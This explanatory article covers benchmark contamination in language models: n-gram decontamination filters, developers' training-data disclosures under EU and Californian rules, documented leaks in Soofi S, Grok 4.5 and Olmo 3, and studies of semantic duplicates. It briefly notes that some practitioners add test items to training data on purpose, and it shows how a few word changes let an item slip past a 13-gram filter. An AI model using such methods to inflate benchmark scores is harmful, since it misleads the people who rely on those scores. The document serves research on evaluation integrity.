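# Why benchmark items cannot be checked against the training data of closed language models, and what benchmark builders can still do

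## What it means to check a benchmark item against training data

A benchmark is a set of test questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. For large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, benchmark scores influence which model people consider strongest and which training methods developers keep. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that stand in for an ability nobody can observe directly. Its worked example is GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems. The ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the reference answer. Each problem, with its reference answer, is an item.

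Benchmark items matter only as a sample of the kind of problem being tested. A teacher who sets twenty long-division problems wants to know whether students can do long division in general. If a model's training data included the items, a high score on them may not carry over to other problems of that kind. The way developers build models makes it likely that the training data did include them.

### How an item gets into training data

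Developers first pre-train a language model on an enormous body of text, called the corpus. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) and picks up most of its knowledge at this stage. Post-training then prepares the model for its intended work, using example answers for it to imitate and reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and the training favours the successful ones. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six models. Four of them share a pre-training corpus of 22 trillion tokens, which is too much text for anyone to check by reading. Roughly 10 trillion tokens of the team's pre-training data are synthetic, meaning that language models generated them.

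Benchmark items enter training data most directly through the benchmark's own release. Builders often publish their items in a public code repository, and the crawlers that collect web text for training pick the files up. People also copy the items into other web pages. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups, and the same happens in forum threads when someone posts a question and someone else explains the answer. *K2-Horizon* adds public training datasets that include the test portion of a benchmark, and synthetic data generated from benchmark problems. Some practitioners also add test items to the training data deliberately to raise a score.

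An item's source material can also be older than the benchmark. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 42.6% of benchmarks reused data from earlier benchmarks, and 38.2% drew on human exams or other existing sources. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) gives the example of a private clinical-genomics benchmark whose builders wrote the questions from published case reports. The builders never release the questions, but the case reports, which contain the answers, are already in ordinary web crawls.

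### Exposure, memorisation, contamination and score inflation

Angulo and colleagues begin with two students who both score 92% on the same exam, one of whom worked through every question while the other had seen the answer key. We cannot tell from the marks alone which student is which. Several different things could be true of the student who saw the key, and discussions of language models often fail to distinguish them.

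A model has been exposed to a benchmark item if the item, or a version of it, was in the model's training data. This remains true even if the model retained nothing from the item, just as a student who glanced at an answer key and forgot all of it has still seen it.

A model has memorised a training text when it has stored content specific to that text, which is different from knowing the subject. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training text that states the value of 2 to the power of 100, a 31-digit number. A model that later produces the number may have stored it or may have calculated it. The paper counts only the information specific to the training text as unintended memorisation. It measures this in bits, as the amount by which the trained model shortens a compressed version of the text, beyond what a reference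 model of the same kind of text already allows.

Contamination is prior exposure that lets a student gain marks without using the ability the exam is meant to measure. Whether exposure counts as contamination depends on what that ability is. Reading a list of capital cities doesn't contaminate an exam on capitals, because that is how students learn them. But an exam meant to test whether students can find proofs is contaminated if they have already read proofs of the same theorems.

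Score inflation is the number of points in the student's 92 that came from seeing the answer key. If the student would have scored 74 without the key, the inflation is 18 points. If the student would have scored 92 anyway, it is zero despite the exposure. We don't know which score the student would have received, because the student never took the exam without the key.

Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, got around this by controlling which answers the models saw in training. Singh wrote multiple-choice programming tasks whose right answer depended on a private fact that nobody could work out from the task. Singh then trained two variants of each model, one on the facts for half of the tasks and the other on the facts for the remaining half, so for every task one variant had seen the answer and the other had not. Without exposure, the models scored about 25%, which is chance with four options.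 Exposure raised scores by 3.22 to 10.66 percentage points, depending on the model and the kind of task. These increases are specific to that set-up, and Singh does not offer them as a correction for anyone else's scores.

For a model already on the market, there is usually no otherwise identical model trained without the benchmark items, so researchers can only put bounds on how much exposure raised its scores. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examines four public base models, that is, models before post-training. After answering the question in its prompt, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out other test items that were not in the prompt. Across all its outputs, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including the reference solutions and, in one case, the original typing error. If every item it recited is marked wrong, its average over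 20 benchmarks falls from 85.17 to 68.55. The 16.6-point difference is an upper bound on how much those items inflated its average, since the model might have solved many of them without having seen them before.

### Searching a corpus for one item

Item-level decontamination means searching the training data for each benchmark item and then either removing the matching text or leaving the matched item out of the score. One could compare meanings, but that costs too much over a whole corpus. As *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) notes, developers mostly match strings of words. Their usual tool is an n-gram filter, an n-gram being a run of n consecutive words. The 13-word version goes back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, and such a filter works roughly like this:

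1. Put the items in lower case and ignore punctuation and spacing, so that layout cannot hide a match. *MixtureVitae* (2025), the paper on an open training dataset, also strips out very common words and standard exam instructions.
2. Cut each item into every run of 13 words it contains. An item of 40 words has 28 of them: words 1 to 13, words 2 to 14, and so on up to words 28 to 40.
3. Store all the runs in an index.
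4. Cut the training text in the same way and look up each run in the index.
5. Where a run turns up, delete training text or drop the item.

Practice differs most at the last step, handling the matches. The GPT-3 team cut out the matching 13 words and a window of 200 characters around them. The K2 Team removes the whole document, but only when the overlap is close enough. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) describes the other remedy, which is to recompute the score without the matched items. Dropping 161 of 36,934 items changed the score gap between two ways of selecting training data from 3.11 to 3.16 percentage points.

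The weakness of the method is plain from a small example. Here is an invented item of exactly 40 words:

> Every morning a baker bakes twelve trays of forty rolls. By noon customers have bought nine trays, and the baker gives the rest to a nearby school. How many rolls does the school receive in total over five consecutive mornings?

Word 13 is "customers", word 26 is "nearby" and word 39 is "consecutive". Replacing them with "shoppers", "local" and "successive" leaves the problem and its answer, 600, unchanged. The longest stretches of original wording are now words 1 to 12, 14 to 25 and 27 to 38, each 12 words long. All 28 runs of 13 consecutive words in the item therefore include a changed word, so a 13-gram filter finds no match, even though 37 of the 40 words are the same.

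In general, an item of L words escapes an n-gram filter after L/n well-placed changes, rounded down. Shorter runs are harder to escape (the baker problem needs five changes with 8-word runs), but they also match more unrelated text that happens to share a phrase. An item can also escape by accident, because a student who retells the problem on a forum will change more than three words, and a translation changes all of them.

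Developers who use these filters acknowledge their limits. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), on synthetic textbooks, describes a filter that flags a document for a single shared 13-gram, but states that it catches only verbatim overlap. The K2 Team looks for 8-word runs, extends each match word by word and gives rare phrases more weight. It removed 88,625 documents containing 197,149 matches, most of them near-exact copies. *K2-Horizon* states that the search will not find a paraphrased or translated item. Software faults also cause misses. The first version of the filter for *Olmo 3* (2025), a model from the Allen Institute for AI, failed to screen for one well-known reading test because of an error in preparing the text.

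A training text can overlap heavily with a benchmark question without giving away the answer, as *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) points out. The K2 Team allows for this by scoring a document that copies only the question lower than one that copies the whole item.

### Who can search, and who can only change the test

All of this requires the training corpus, which the developer has. The developer can search it, delete matches before training, or discount the matched items afterwards. But developers look only for the benchmarks they think to check. The K2 Team scanned its data against 208 benchmarks, then removed matches for the 18 on which it reports results but not for the other 190.

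A benchmark builder can reword items, replace them, keep them private or write new ones, but cannot remove text from a model's training data. How much of that data the builder can inspect depends on what the developer releases.

| Kind of model | What outsiders get | Can they search the training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-weight | Text output, through an interface | No |
| Open-weight | The model's parameters, and so the probability it assigns to any text | Usually not |
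| Open-data | The parameters and the training data | Yes, as far as the release is complete |

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) names Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM as models with open data. K2-Horizon also has open data, but its developers do not redistribute the multilingual text or the public datasets they used, so a complete search requires collecting those elsewhere. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) objects to the common practice of calling any downloadable model "open source", because most such releases leave out the datasets. Checking an item therefore depends on whether the developers have disclosed the training data, and for most open-weight models, as for closed ones, they have not.

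### The argument against certifying an item

Put together, these facts suggest that a benchmark builder cannot certify an item as clean for a model with undisclosed data. The argument has three premises:

1. To clear an item, one must search the model's training data for it.
2. Outsiders cannot search data that the developer has not disclosed.
3. A model's behaviour does not reliably reveal whether the model saw the item.

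An item does not need to be searched for if its builder wrote it after training ended or never shared it, because it cannot have been in the training data, though the source it was based on may well have been. For other items, a search is necessary but not enough, because a training text can teach the solution to an item in entirely different words.

It seems obvious that outsiders cannot search undisclosed training data, so the main question is how far a developer's published account can substitute for a search. Outsiders may read that the developer ran a filter and still not know whether it covered the benchmark they are checking, or what it would have missed.

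Most of the dispute is about what a model's behaviour can show. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base shows that output can reveal exposure. When a model reproduces long test items word for word, including a typing error that nobody would invent, exposure is the only sensible explanation. But a model that recites nothing may still have been trained on the item and stored too little to repeat it. A short correct answer doesn't establish exposure either, since, as Morris and colleagues observe, a model can add two numbers without having been trained on that sum. Membership tests, which try to infer exposure from a model's outputs or probabilities, face the same difficulty, and Morris and colleagues predict that they will be unreliable for the average piece of text in most modern models. Angulo and colleagues conclude that for closed-weight models the honest entry under contamination is often "unknown".

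An item whose status is unknown may still be clean. The argument gives no reason to think that any particular item leaked, and developers who searched their training data found no near-verbatim copies of many items. The K2 Team found no match in its data for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 34.6% of GPQA-Main, the larger set from which the Diamond questions come. A finding about an item therefore applies to only one model, and a builder who could clear a question for K2-Horizon would still not know whether it was in ERNIE's training data.

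## What developers disclose about training data, and why it cannot settle a single item

A benchmark builder who cannot search a model's training data can still read what the developer has published about it. In 2026 that might be one sentence, a form of a few pages, or a list of every source with its size.

### What developers publish

A one-sentence description of the training data usually appears in the system card, the report developers issue with a new model. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes the training data as "a proprietary mix of publicly available information from the internet", together with public and private datasets and synthetic data.

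Suppose a builder has posted an item in a public code repository. The item is publicly available information from the internet, so it may well be in Anthropic's training data. But the crawler may have missed that page, or a filter may have removed it. Anthropic's description of the data would be accurate whether or not the item was included.

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish longer accounts, because EU law now requires them. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the text data at more than 10 trillion tokens. The only dataset it names is Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that anyone can download for free. It describes everything else by type: pages from OpenAI's own crawler, private datasets from third parties, conversations from products such as ChatGPT (subject to users' settings), tasks that professionals wrote for OpenAI, and synthetic data from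 earlier models, including GPT-5.6. If GPT-5.6 had memorised a benchmark item, it could have reproduced the item in that synthetic data.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) describes the training data of Claude Opus 5 in much the same way. It names Common Crawl and mentions specialised datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face, but does not identify those datasets. GitHub and Hugging Face are among the sites where builders most often post their benchmarks. A builder who posted a benchmark on either site therefore cannot tell from the summary whether it was one of the datasets Anthropic took.

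Releasing a model's parameters doesn't oblige a developer to say more about its training data. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, complain that most open models come with little more than a total token count. Their own model, Soofi S, built by a German consortium, comes close to being an open-data model. For each source, they report the number of tokens, how many times the model went through them, and their share of the mix. They estimate that outsiders can rebuild about 99% of the mix. The exception is a licensed archive of German newspapers and trade journals, which outsiders cannot search. It makes up 1.3% of the roughly 23 trillion tokens in the data pool for the first and longest phase of training, or about 300 billion tokens, counting repeats.

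NVIDIA also releases training datasets along with its models, as *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) explains. But each of the two models in that report began with the parameters of an older Nemotron model and then trained on 1 trillion tokens to imitate the predictions of a larger one. Anyone tracing everything that could have reached Super or Lightning would have to search the older models' training data too.

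### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, including open models, to publish a summary of the model's training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form they must fill in. The level of detail required depends on where the data came from.

| Data | What the provider must publish |
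|---|---|
| All text | Total size, in one of three ranges, the highest being "more than 10 trillion tokens" |
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones, and a general description of the rest |
| Licensed datasets | Whether there are any, and whether they hold text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Crawled web pages | The top 10% of domain names by amount of content (less for small companies) |
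| User data | Which products it came from |
| Synthetic data | Which models produced it |

A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its kind that the provider used. A provider that used 10 trillion tokens of public text therefore has to name only the datasets with more than 300 billion tokens. A benchmark with 1,000 items of 200 tokens each has 200,000 tokens, so it would have to be 1.5 million times as large to reach that threshold.

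Domain names don't help much either. If github.com is on the list, the builder knows that the provider took something from GitHub, but not which files. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists domains. OpenAI mentions kinds of site, such as patent repositories and document-sharing services. Anthropic also mentions kinds of site, and adds that its sources include sites ending in .com, .org and .net.

The lack of detail is deliberate. The European Commission wanted to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights without forcing companies to reveal trade secrets, and its notice states that providers need not disclose specific works or the exact mix of sources. The Commission recommends but does not require that providers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they used content from a particular domain. This might help a builder who keeps a benchmark on its own website. A "no" would mean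 that the provider did not take the items from that site, though it could still have picked up a copy elsewhere.

The European Commission's AI Office will not search training data for a benchmark item, because the notice rules out any check on whether a provider trained a model on specific content. It examines only the summary. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 do not need a summary until August 2027, so some of the older models in a benchmark's results table may not have one.

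California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, also requires developers of generative AI to post only a high-level summary of their datasets. The summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets and the number of data points, which can be given as a general range.

Compliance with the EU rule has been patchy. In March 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summaries, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. All three have since published at least one. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, tracks the summaries in *GPAI Training Transparency*. It has found 80, and lists another 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which it could find none. The lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness, using the method from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary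 of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026).

Apertus, a Swiss model with open data, gets an A and an A+. GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ and a D+, and Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+. Open weights make little difference. Ministral 3 14B, a downloadable model from the French company Mistral, gets a C for both. These grades measure how well a summary serves the public and rightsholders, not whether anyone can look up an item. Even a perfect summary would only tell a benchmark builder which datasets to search, and the builder would still need access to them.

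### Taking the developer's word for it

Some developers also state that they removed benchmark items from the training data, or that the items did not affect the scores. The EU form has an optional box for other information about data processing, where such a statement would fit. OpenAI and Anthropic both entered "not applicable" there in their summaries for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, although a developer may discuss decontamination elsewhere.

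A reader of such a statement has to trust that the developer searched all of the data, as well as trust the choice of benchmarks and the filter. Even a careful and honest developer can miss some of the data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project whose researchers wrote a script to check their training sources for test items. The script skipped one source because they assumed they were using it only for testing, but they had drawn both the logic test and some of the training data from it. When they finally checked, 175 of the 450 logic items (38.9%) shared a run of 13 words with the training data. The mathematics and common-sense tests had no matches.

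Dropping the 175 items changed the model versions' scores by 0.7 to 22.2 percentage points. The researchers take this uneven effect as a sign that some versions had memorised more than others. If they had not looked again, they could have published a truthful description of their script, and readers would have had no reason to doubt the logic scores.

It is even harder for outsiders to assess claims that exposure to test items did not affect scores. OpenAI made a well-known claim of this kind in its 2023 report on GPT-4, which *SciLitLLM* (2024) summarises. OpenAI took three random 50-character strings from each test item and searched for them in the training data. It reported matches for 73% of the items in a US history exam, 47% in a world history exam and 39% in the LSAT, the American law school admission test. It then compared scores on each full exam with scores on the unmatched items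 alone and found negligible differences.

For the US history exam, let M be GPT-4's score on the matched items and U its score on the unmatched ones. If every item counts equally, the full score is 0.73M + 0.27U, which exceeds U by 0.73(M − U). A negligible difference between the full score and U therefore means that GPT-4 did about equally well on both groups. Perhaps having seen the matched items didn't help. But string searches miss paraphrases, so GPT-4 may also have seen reworded versions of the "unmatched" items, and exposure could have raised both scores by the same amount. The matched items may also have been harder, which could hide any benefit from having seen them. Telling these possibilities apart would require going back to the training data, which only OpenAI can do.

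### Searching the public web instead

OpenAI and Anthropic both name Common Crawl as a source of training data. Anyone can search Common Crawl, so a possible workaround is to search it in place of the private training data.

The tool Infini-gram mini makes exact search practical at this scale. Its developers run a public tracker, the *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, which gives the percentage of items in each benchmark for which the tool found matching text. Here are the figures for five benchmarks in four successive Common Crawl releases from 2025. MGSM consists of GSM8K problems in several languages, and AIME 2024 is an American high-school mathematics competition.

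| Benchmark | 2025-13 | 2025-18 | 2025-21 | 2025-26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 6.9 | 0.7 | 74.2 | 7.3 |
| MGSM | 35.6 | 0.8 | 72.8 | 6.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 13.3 |
| GPQA | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| HumanEval | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The share of GSM8K found in Common Crawl rises from almost none to three-quarters and falls back again within three releases. A plausible explanation is that the crawler found one or two pages containing most of the test in one round and missed them in the others. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic discloses which releases it used or which pages survived its filters. A developer that trained on the second of these releases and one that trained on the third could both truthfully write "Common Crawl" despite very different exposure to GSM8K.

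A hit in such a search shows that the item's text was on the public web when the crawler visited. It doesn't show that any particular developer trained on the page, or that the page included the answer. Infini-gram mini asks people who submit a new test to select the question field for question-and-answer benchmarks and the passage for reading tests. SQuAD, a reading test built on Wikipedia articles, has matches for 40.1% of its items in DCLM-baseline, an open training corpus. Many of those matches may simply be copies of the articles.

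Failing to find an item in these crawls is even weaker evidence. HumanEval hardly appears in any of the four releases (0.6% is one problem out of 164), yet ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base could recite 96% of it. Wherever Baidu's model picked it up, a search of these crawls would have falsely reassured the builder. Developers have many other sources. Anthropic lists its own crawler, licensed and private datasets, some users' conversations, and acquired printed texts, none of which are in Common Crawl's archive as such.

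A builder can still use the tracker to see whether a benchmark is circulating freely. One with matches for 74% of its items is, and it would be unwise to assume that developers have avoided it.

### Two leaks that came to light

In July 2026 two developers acknowledged that benchmark material had got into their training data. Outsiders found the first leak, and the second developer reported its own.

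The first concerns the model Soofi S. Droste and colleagues explain that the team wanted to train it on test-style questions, so they prepared a dataset of paraphrased questions from 25 standard benchmarks, in English and German. They meant to use only the training portion of each benchmark, which builders provide for this kind of purpose. GPQA contains only test questions, but Hugging Face, which hosts them, labels any dataset with a single part "train" by default. The team's software selected data by label, so paraphrased GPQA questions went into the training data in both languages, including questions from GPQA Diamond, on which the team had reported results.

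The team tracked benchmark scores throughout training and saw nothing odd. In the phase that included the paraphrased questions, the GPQA Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4. HumanEval rose by 18.3 points in the same phase, and the science and mathematics part of MMLU, a large multi-subject exam, rose by 9.0. The whole practice dataset made up about 0.05% of the data pool for that phase. Droste and colleagues conclude that heavily diluted paraphrases produce a slow rise that looks just like real improvement.

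The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), first published on 13 July, reported that Soofi S beat an NVIDIA model of identical design by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond, and credited the German team's choice of data. People who had downloaded the practice dataset then noticed the GPQA questions in it. By 24 July the consortium had confirmed the leak and published a corrected report. It is unknown how much of the 9.6-point lead was due to the leak.

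The team withdrew its GPQA results, recalculated the averages for every model in the comparison, and released a cleaned dataset. It also audited the other benchmarks in the collection and found the same mistake with three more: TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks. It had never reported results on those three, but it disclosed the problem so that nobody who tests Soofi S on them will mistake the scores for ability. The team now uses a hand-made list to check which part of each benchmark is meant for training, and it screens the final data for overlapping runs of words. The list deals with the cause, but the word search probably wouldn't have caught this leak, since the questions were paraphrases and some were in German.

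Nicolas Flores-Herr, an adviser to the project, told The Decoder that the incident proves the value of openness, because outsiders could find the fault only by looking at the data. He has an obvious interest in that view, but the facts support it. The developers had missed the error and nothing in the model's scores revealed it, so if the data had been secret, the 9.6-point lead would probably still be accepted.

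The second case involves Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool and trained the model Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI. Cursor also has its own benchmark, CursorBench. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes its items as ambiguous tasks, spread over several files, from real sessions with Cursor's software. In a footnote to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the company disclosed that an older snapshot of its own code base had entered the training data by accident and gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. It could not tell how large the advantage was. It left the CursorBench score out of the announcement, removed the code from the data for future models, and began a larger update of the benchmark. (Its product page for Grok 4.5 nevertheless lists CursorBench among the results.)

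Cursor mentions only the code base in its footnote and does not state that the tasks or their solutions leaked. The code base is an asset, meaning material that a task needs besides its wording. A programmer who already knows a code base finds bugs in it faster than a newcomer, and a model that has trained on the code may have a similar advantage. A search of the training data for the wording of the tasks could have found no match.

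No outsider could have discovered this. The company says training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, and handyai reports in *Model Drop* that SpaceXAI released no model card. Cursor found out because it owned the benchmark and the code and had helped train the model. If a university group's code had accidentally been included in the same training run, the group would have had to hope that someone at Cursor or SpaceXAI noticed and chose to mention it.

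These cases don't show that Soofi S or Grok 4.5 has dirtier training data than a model with no reported leaks, because the number of reported leaks depends on both how many there are and how easy they are to find. Suppose one developer publishes its data, which contains 2 leaks, and outsiders find 90% of such leaks. A second developer publishes nothing and has 10 leaks, of which 5% become known. On average, the public will hear of 1.8 leaks at the first developer and 0.5 at the second, so the second will seem cleaner even though it has five times as many.

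## What counts as a copy, and what a copy does to a score

Even if a developer published all of its training data, a benchmark builder searching it would still have to decide what counts as a copy of an item. Word-for-word copies are easy to recognise, but a model can also learn to solve an item from a training text that shares no sentence with it. And a copy may have raised the model's score a lot or not at all.

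### Exact, near and semantic duplicates

An exact duplicate is a training text that contains an item word for word, apart from formatting. A near duplicate keeps most of the wording, like the baker problem with three of its 40 words replaced. A semantic duplicate can have entirely different wording, as long as learning from it is enough to solve the item. The paraphrased GPQA questions in Soofi S's training data are semantic duplicates.

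Near duplicates also occur within benchmarks. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* reports that all the commonly used benchmarks it examined contain questions that nearly repeat one another or that reveal the answer to another question. This often happens because the builders wrote several questions from the same document. A model trained on one leaked item can therefore do better on items that never leaked.

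*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a semantic duplicate from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, so that [1, [2, [3, 4]]] becomes [1, 2, 3, 4]. The reference solution keeps a stack of lists it has yet to unpack, takes elements off the end one at a time, and reverses the result. In Olmo 3's published training data, the researchers found a function that works through the list from the front and calls itself whenever it meets another list. A search for long runs of shared words won't connect the two programs, because their variable names, comments and methods differ, but anyone who has learnt to write either one can do the exercise.

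*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) showed early on that searching for matching runs of words misses many reworded test items. The researchers also tried comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes for texts so that similar meanings get similar lists. This missed fewer reworded items but flagged many training texts that were merely on the same topic, even with a strict threshold. The researchers therefore used embeddings to retrieve the training texts most similar to each item, then asked a strong language model whether each text was a rephrasing of the item.

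### Searching Olmo 3's training data by meaning

Spiesberger and colleagues used the same approach on a much larger body of text. They computed embeddings for all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1% of its pre-training data, about 260 gigabytes altogether, which took two days on eight high-end graphics processors. They then searched for duplicates of MBPP and of CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems. For each benchmark item, they found the most similar 0.1% of texts in each of five training datasets and took either the 100 closest or 100 at random as candidates. They used one Gemini model to classify each candidate as a semantic duplicate or not, and a stronger one to check those the first had marked as duplicates.

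Every MBPP item and 75.9% of the CodeForces problems had at least one semantic duplicate. The search had to go well down the list of candidates, because the closest match was a duplicate for only 28.4% of the CodeForces problems.

To test the first judge, the researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand. The judge accepted at least 96% of the pairs they labelled exact or equivalent, but where the training text set a broader problem that included the item, it missed 30.4% of the pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that their prevalence figures are lower bounds.

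The share of items with at least one duplicate is less certain, because every item has hundreds of chances to produce a false alarm. If a judge wrongly accepts only 1% of non-duplicates, an item with 100 candidates and no real duplicate still has a 63% chance of appearing to have one. The stronger model's check must have removed some false alarms, but the hand-labelled sample is too small to show how many remain. The MBPP result holds regardless, because about 40% of the candidates drawn at random from the top 0.1% were duplicates, far more than the judge's errors could explain. The CodeForces figure could be somewhat too high or too low.

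The researchers also had a language model sort 2,350 of the confirmed pairs by the way in which the training text duplicated the item.

| How the training text relates to the item | CodeForces (%) | MBPP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost word for word | 15.3 | 2.2 |
| Reworded in the same language | 9.9 | 19.3 |
| In another programming language | 0.3 | 7.9 |
| In another human language | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Opposite question, same logic | 1.6 | 4.1 |
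| More general problem | 8.0 | 22.6 |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2 | 42.9 |

Most people would call a reworded item a copy. The last and largest row is more debatable. The task in one MBPP item is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a string. The search matched it with the well-known exercise of finding the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first problem into the second. A model that has learnt the well-known exercise still has to recognise this connection, which is arguably part of what a programming test should measure.

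MBPP also covers basic tasks, such as computing the volume of a sphere, that appear in any large collection of code and that everyone meets when learning to program. The finding that 100% of MBPP has semantic duplicates therefore doesn't mean that all of it is contaminated. Builders can't require a clean item to have no semantic duplicate in the training data, because in some subjects no item would pass.

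### What word filters remove

Spiesberger and colleagues next ran the confirmed pairs through filters that developers have described in their model reports. The 50-character search that OpenAI used for GPT-4 removed 6.52% of the CodeForces pairs, the most of any of these filters. The 13-word filter from GPT-3 removed 6.09%, Olmo 3's filter removed 5.83%, and the filter Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4.5 removed 0.78%. None of these filters removed more than 0.27% of the MBPP pairs. All the methods together, including several standard tools for finding copied text and code, removed only 10.87% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.57% of the MBPP pairs.

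These percentages make the filters look worse than they are. The Olmo team had already filtered much of the data against the benchmarks it uses, including MBPP, so many of the copies that a word search could find were gone before the researchers began. The filters also weren't designed to find different problems that use the same algorithm. Still, 15.3% of the CodeForces pairs were almost word-for-word copies, and the combined filters removed fewer pairs than that.

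Exact copies got through as well. The Olmo team filtered all of its post-training data to remove examples that contained at least half of a benchmark item's 8-word runs. Yet the data for the final reinforcement learning stage included exact duplicates of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles the team uses to report results. Any working 8-word filter should catch an exact copy, so the team probably applied the filter incorrectly. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the increase. The team has since fixed the error.

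### What a developer with full access can do

Olmo 3's developers put most of their decontamination effort into the data for midtraining, a late phase of pre-training on a smaller amount of better text. *Olmo 3* describes their tool, which first samples runs of words at regular intervals from each training document and looks them up in an index of benchmark items. When it finds a match, it then checks the neighbouring runs in both directions and counts how many match the same item, giving up on that item after 11 misses. Tolerating some misses lets the tool detect copies with small edits.

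The tool then computes a score in which rare runs of words count for more than common ones. For an item with a question and an answer, the standard weights are 75% for the question and 25% for the answer. A document that has 90% of the question and all of the answer scores 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.925. If the score exceeds a threshold, which the team set after reading many examples, the tool removes the document.

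All of this depends on the tool finding a first match. Spiesberger and colleagues list its runs as 13 words long, so it would probably miss the altered baker problem, whose longest unchanged stretch is 12 words.

A language model can catch more copies. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), on a model for computer security, describes a pipeline that looks for exact copies and shared runs of 8 words, then uses embeddings to find training texts with a similar meaning. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA combined two measures of overlap with a language model as judge for its October 2026 models. It checked 30 benchmarks and removed 20,671 training samples that matched 1,808 questions, or about 11 per question. The removed samples included items that someone had translated, reworded or placed inside a longer text.

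But comparing every item with every training text would take a judge more computation than any developer can provide. The judge therefore checks only the candidates that a less computationally demanding method has selected, and it can't catch duplicates that method missed. Someone also has to decide how broadly the judge should define "duplicate". Under the broadest definition, NVIDIA would have to delete much of the training data that teaches a model to program.

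The Olmo team also tested how its cleaning affected scores by running the same 100-billion-token midtraining phase with and without the matched documents. The uncleaned data contained entire test sets, many from public collections that other developers had built from benchmarks. Removing the matched documents lowered scores on some tests, such as the reading tests DROP and SQuAD. Part of the decrease may come from losing legitimate training material, because the team also removed the training portion of each benchmark, including more than 60,000 DROP examples.

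On other benchmarks it made no difference. GSM8K had leaked completely, yet the model trained on the cleaned data scored higher on it. The developers of Marin, another open model, had seen the same thing, and the Olmo team points to their explanation that the leaked copies were formatted differently from the test. So even a complete exact copy of a benchmark in the training data does not guarantee a higher score.

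### What semantic duplicates do to a score

To measure the effect of duplicates directly, Spiesberger and colleagues gave a finished Olmo 3 model additional training, known as fine-tuning. They split each of three benchmarks into halves, trained the model on duplicates of the items in one half, and tested it on the original items from both. The "unseen" items in the other half had no duplicates in the fine-tuning data, so any improvement on them can't come from recalling those items. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the reasoning for the training examples.

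The researchers tracked a second benchmark from a related field as a control. If a model has improved at reasoning in general, its score on the control should rise too.

| Benchmark (control) | Training | Seen items (%) | Unseen items (%) | Control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (TrueDetective) | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
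| ZebraLogic (ARC-Challenge) | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
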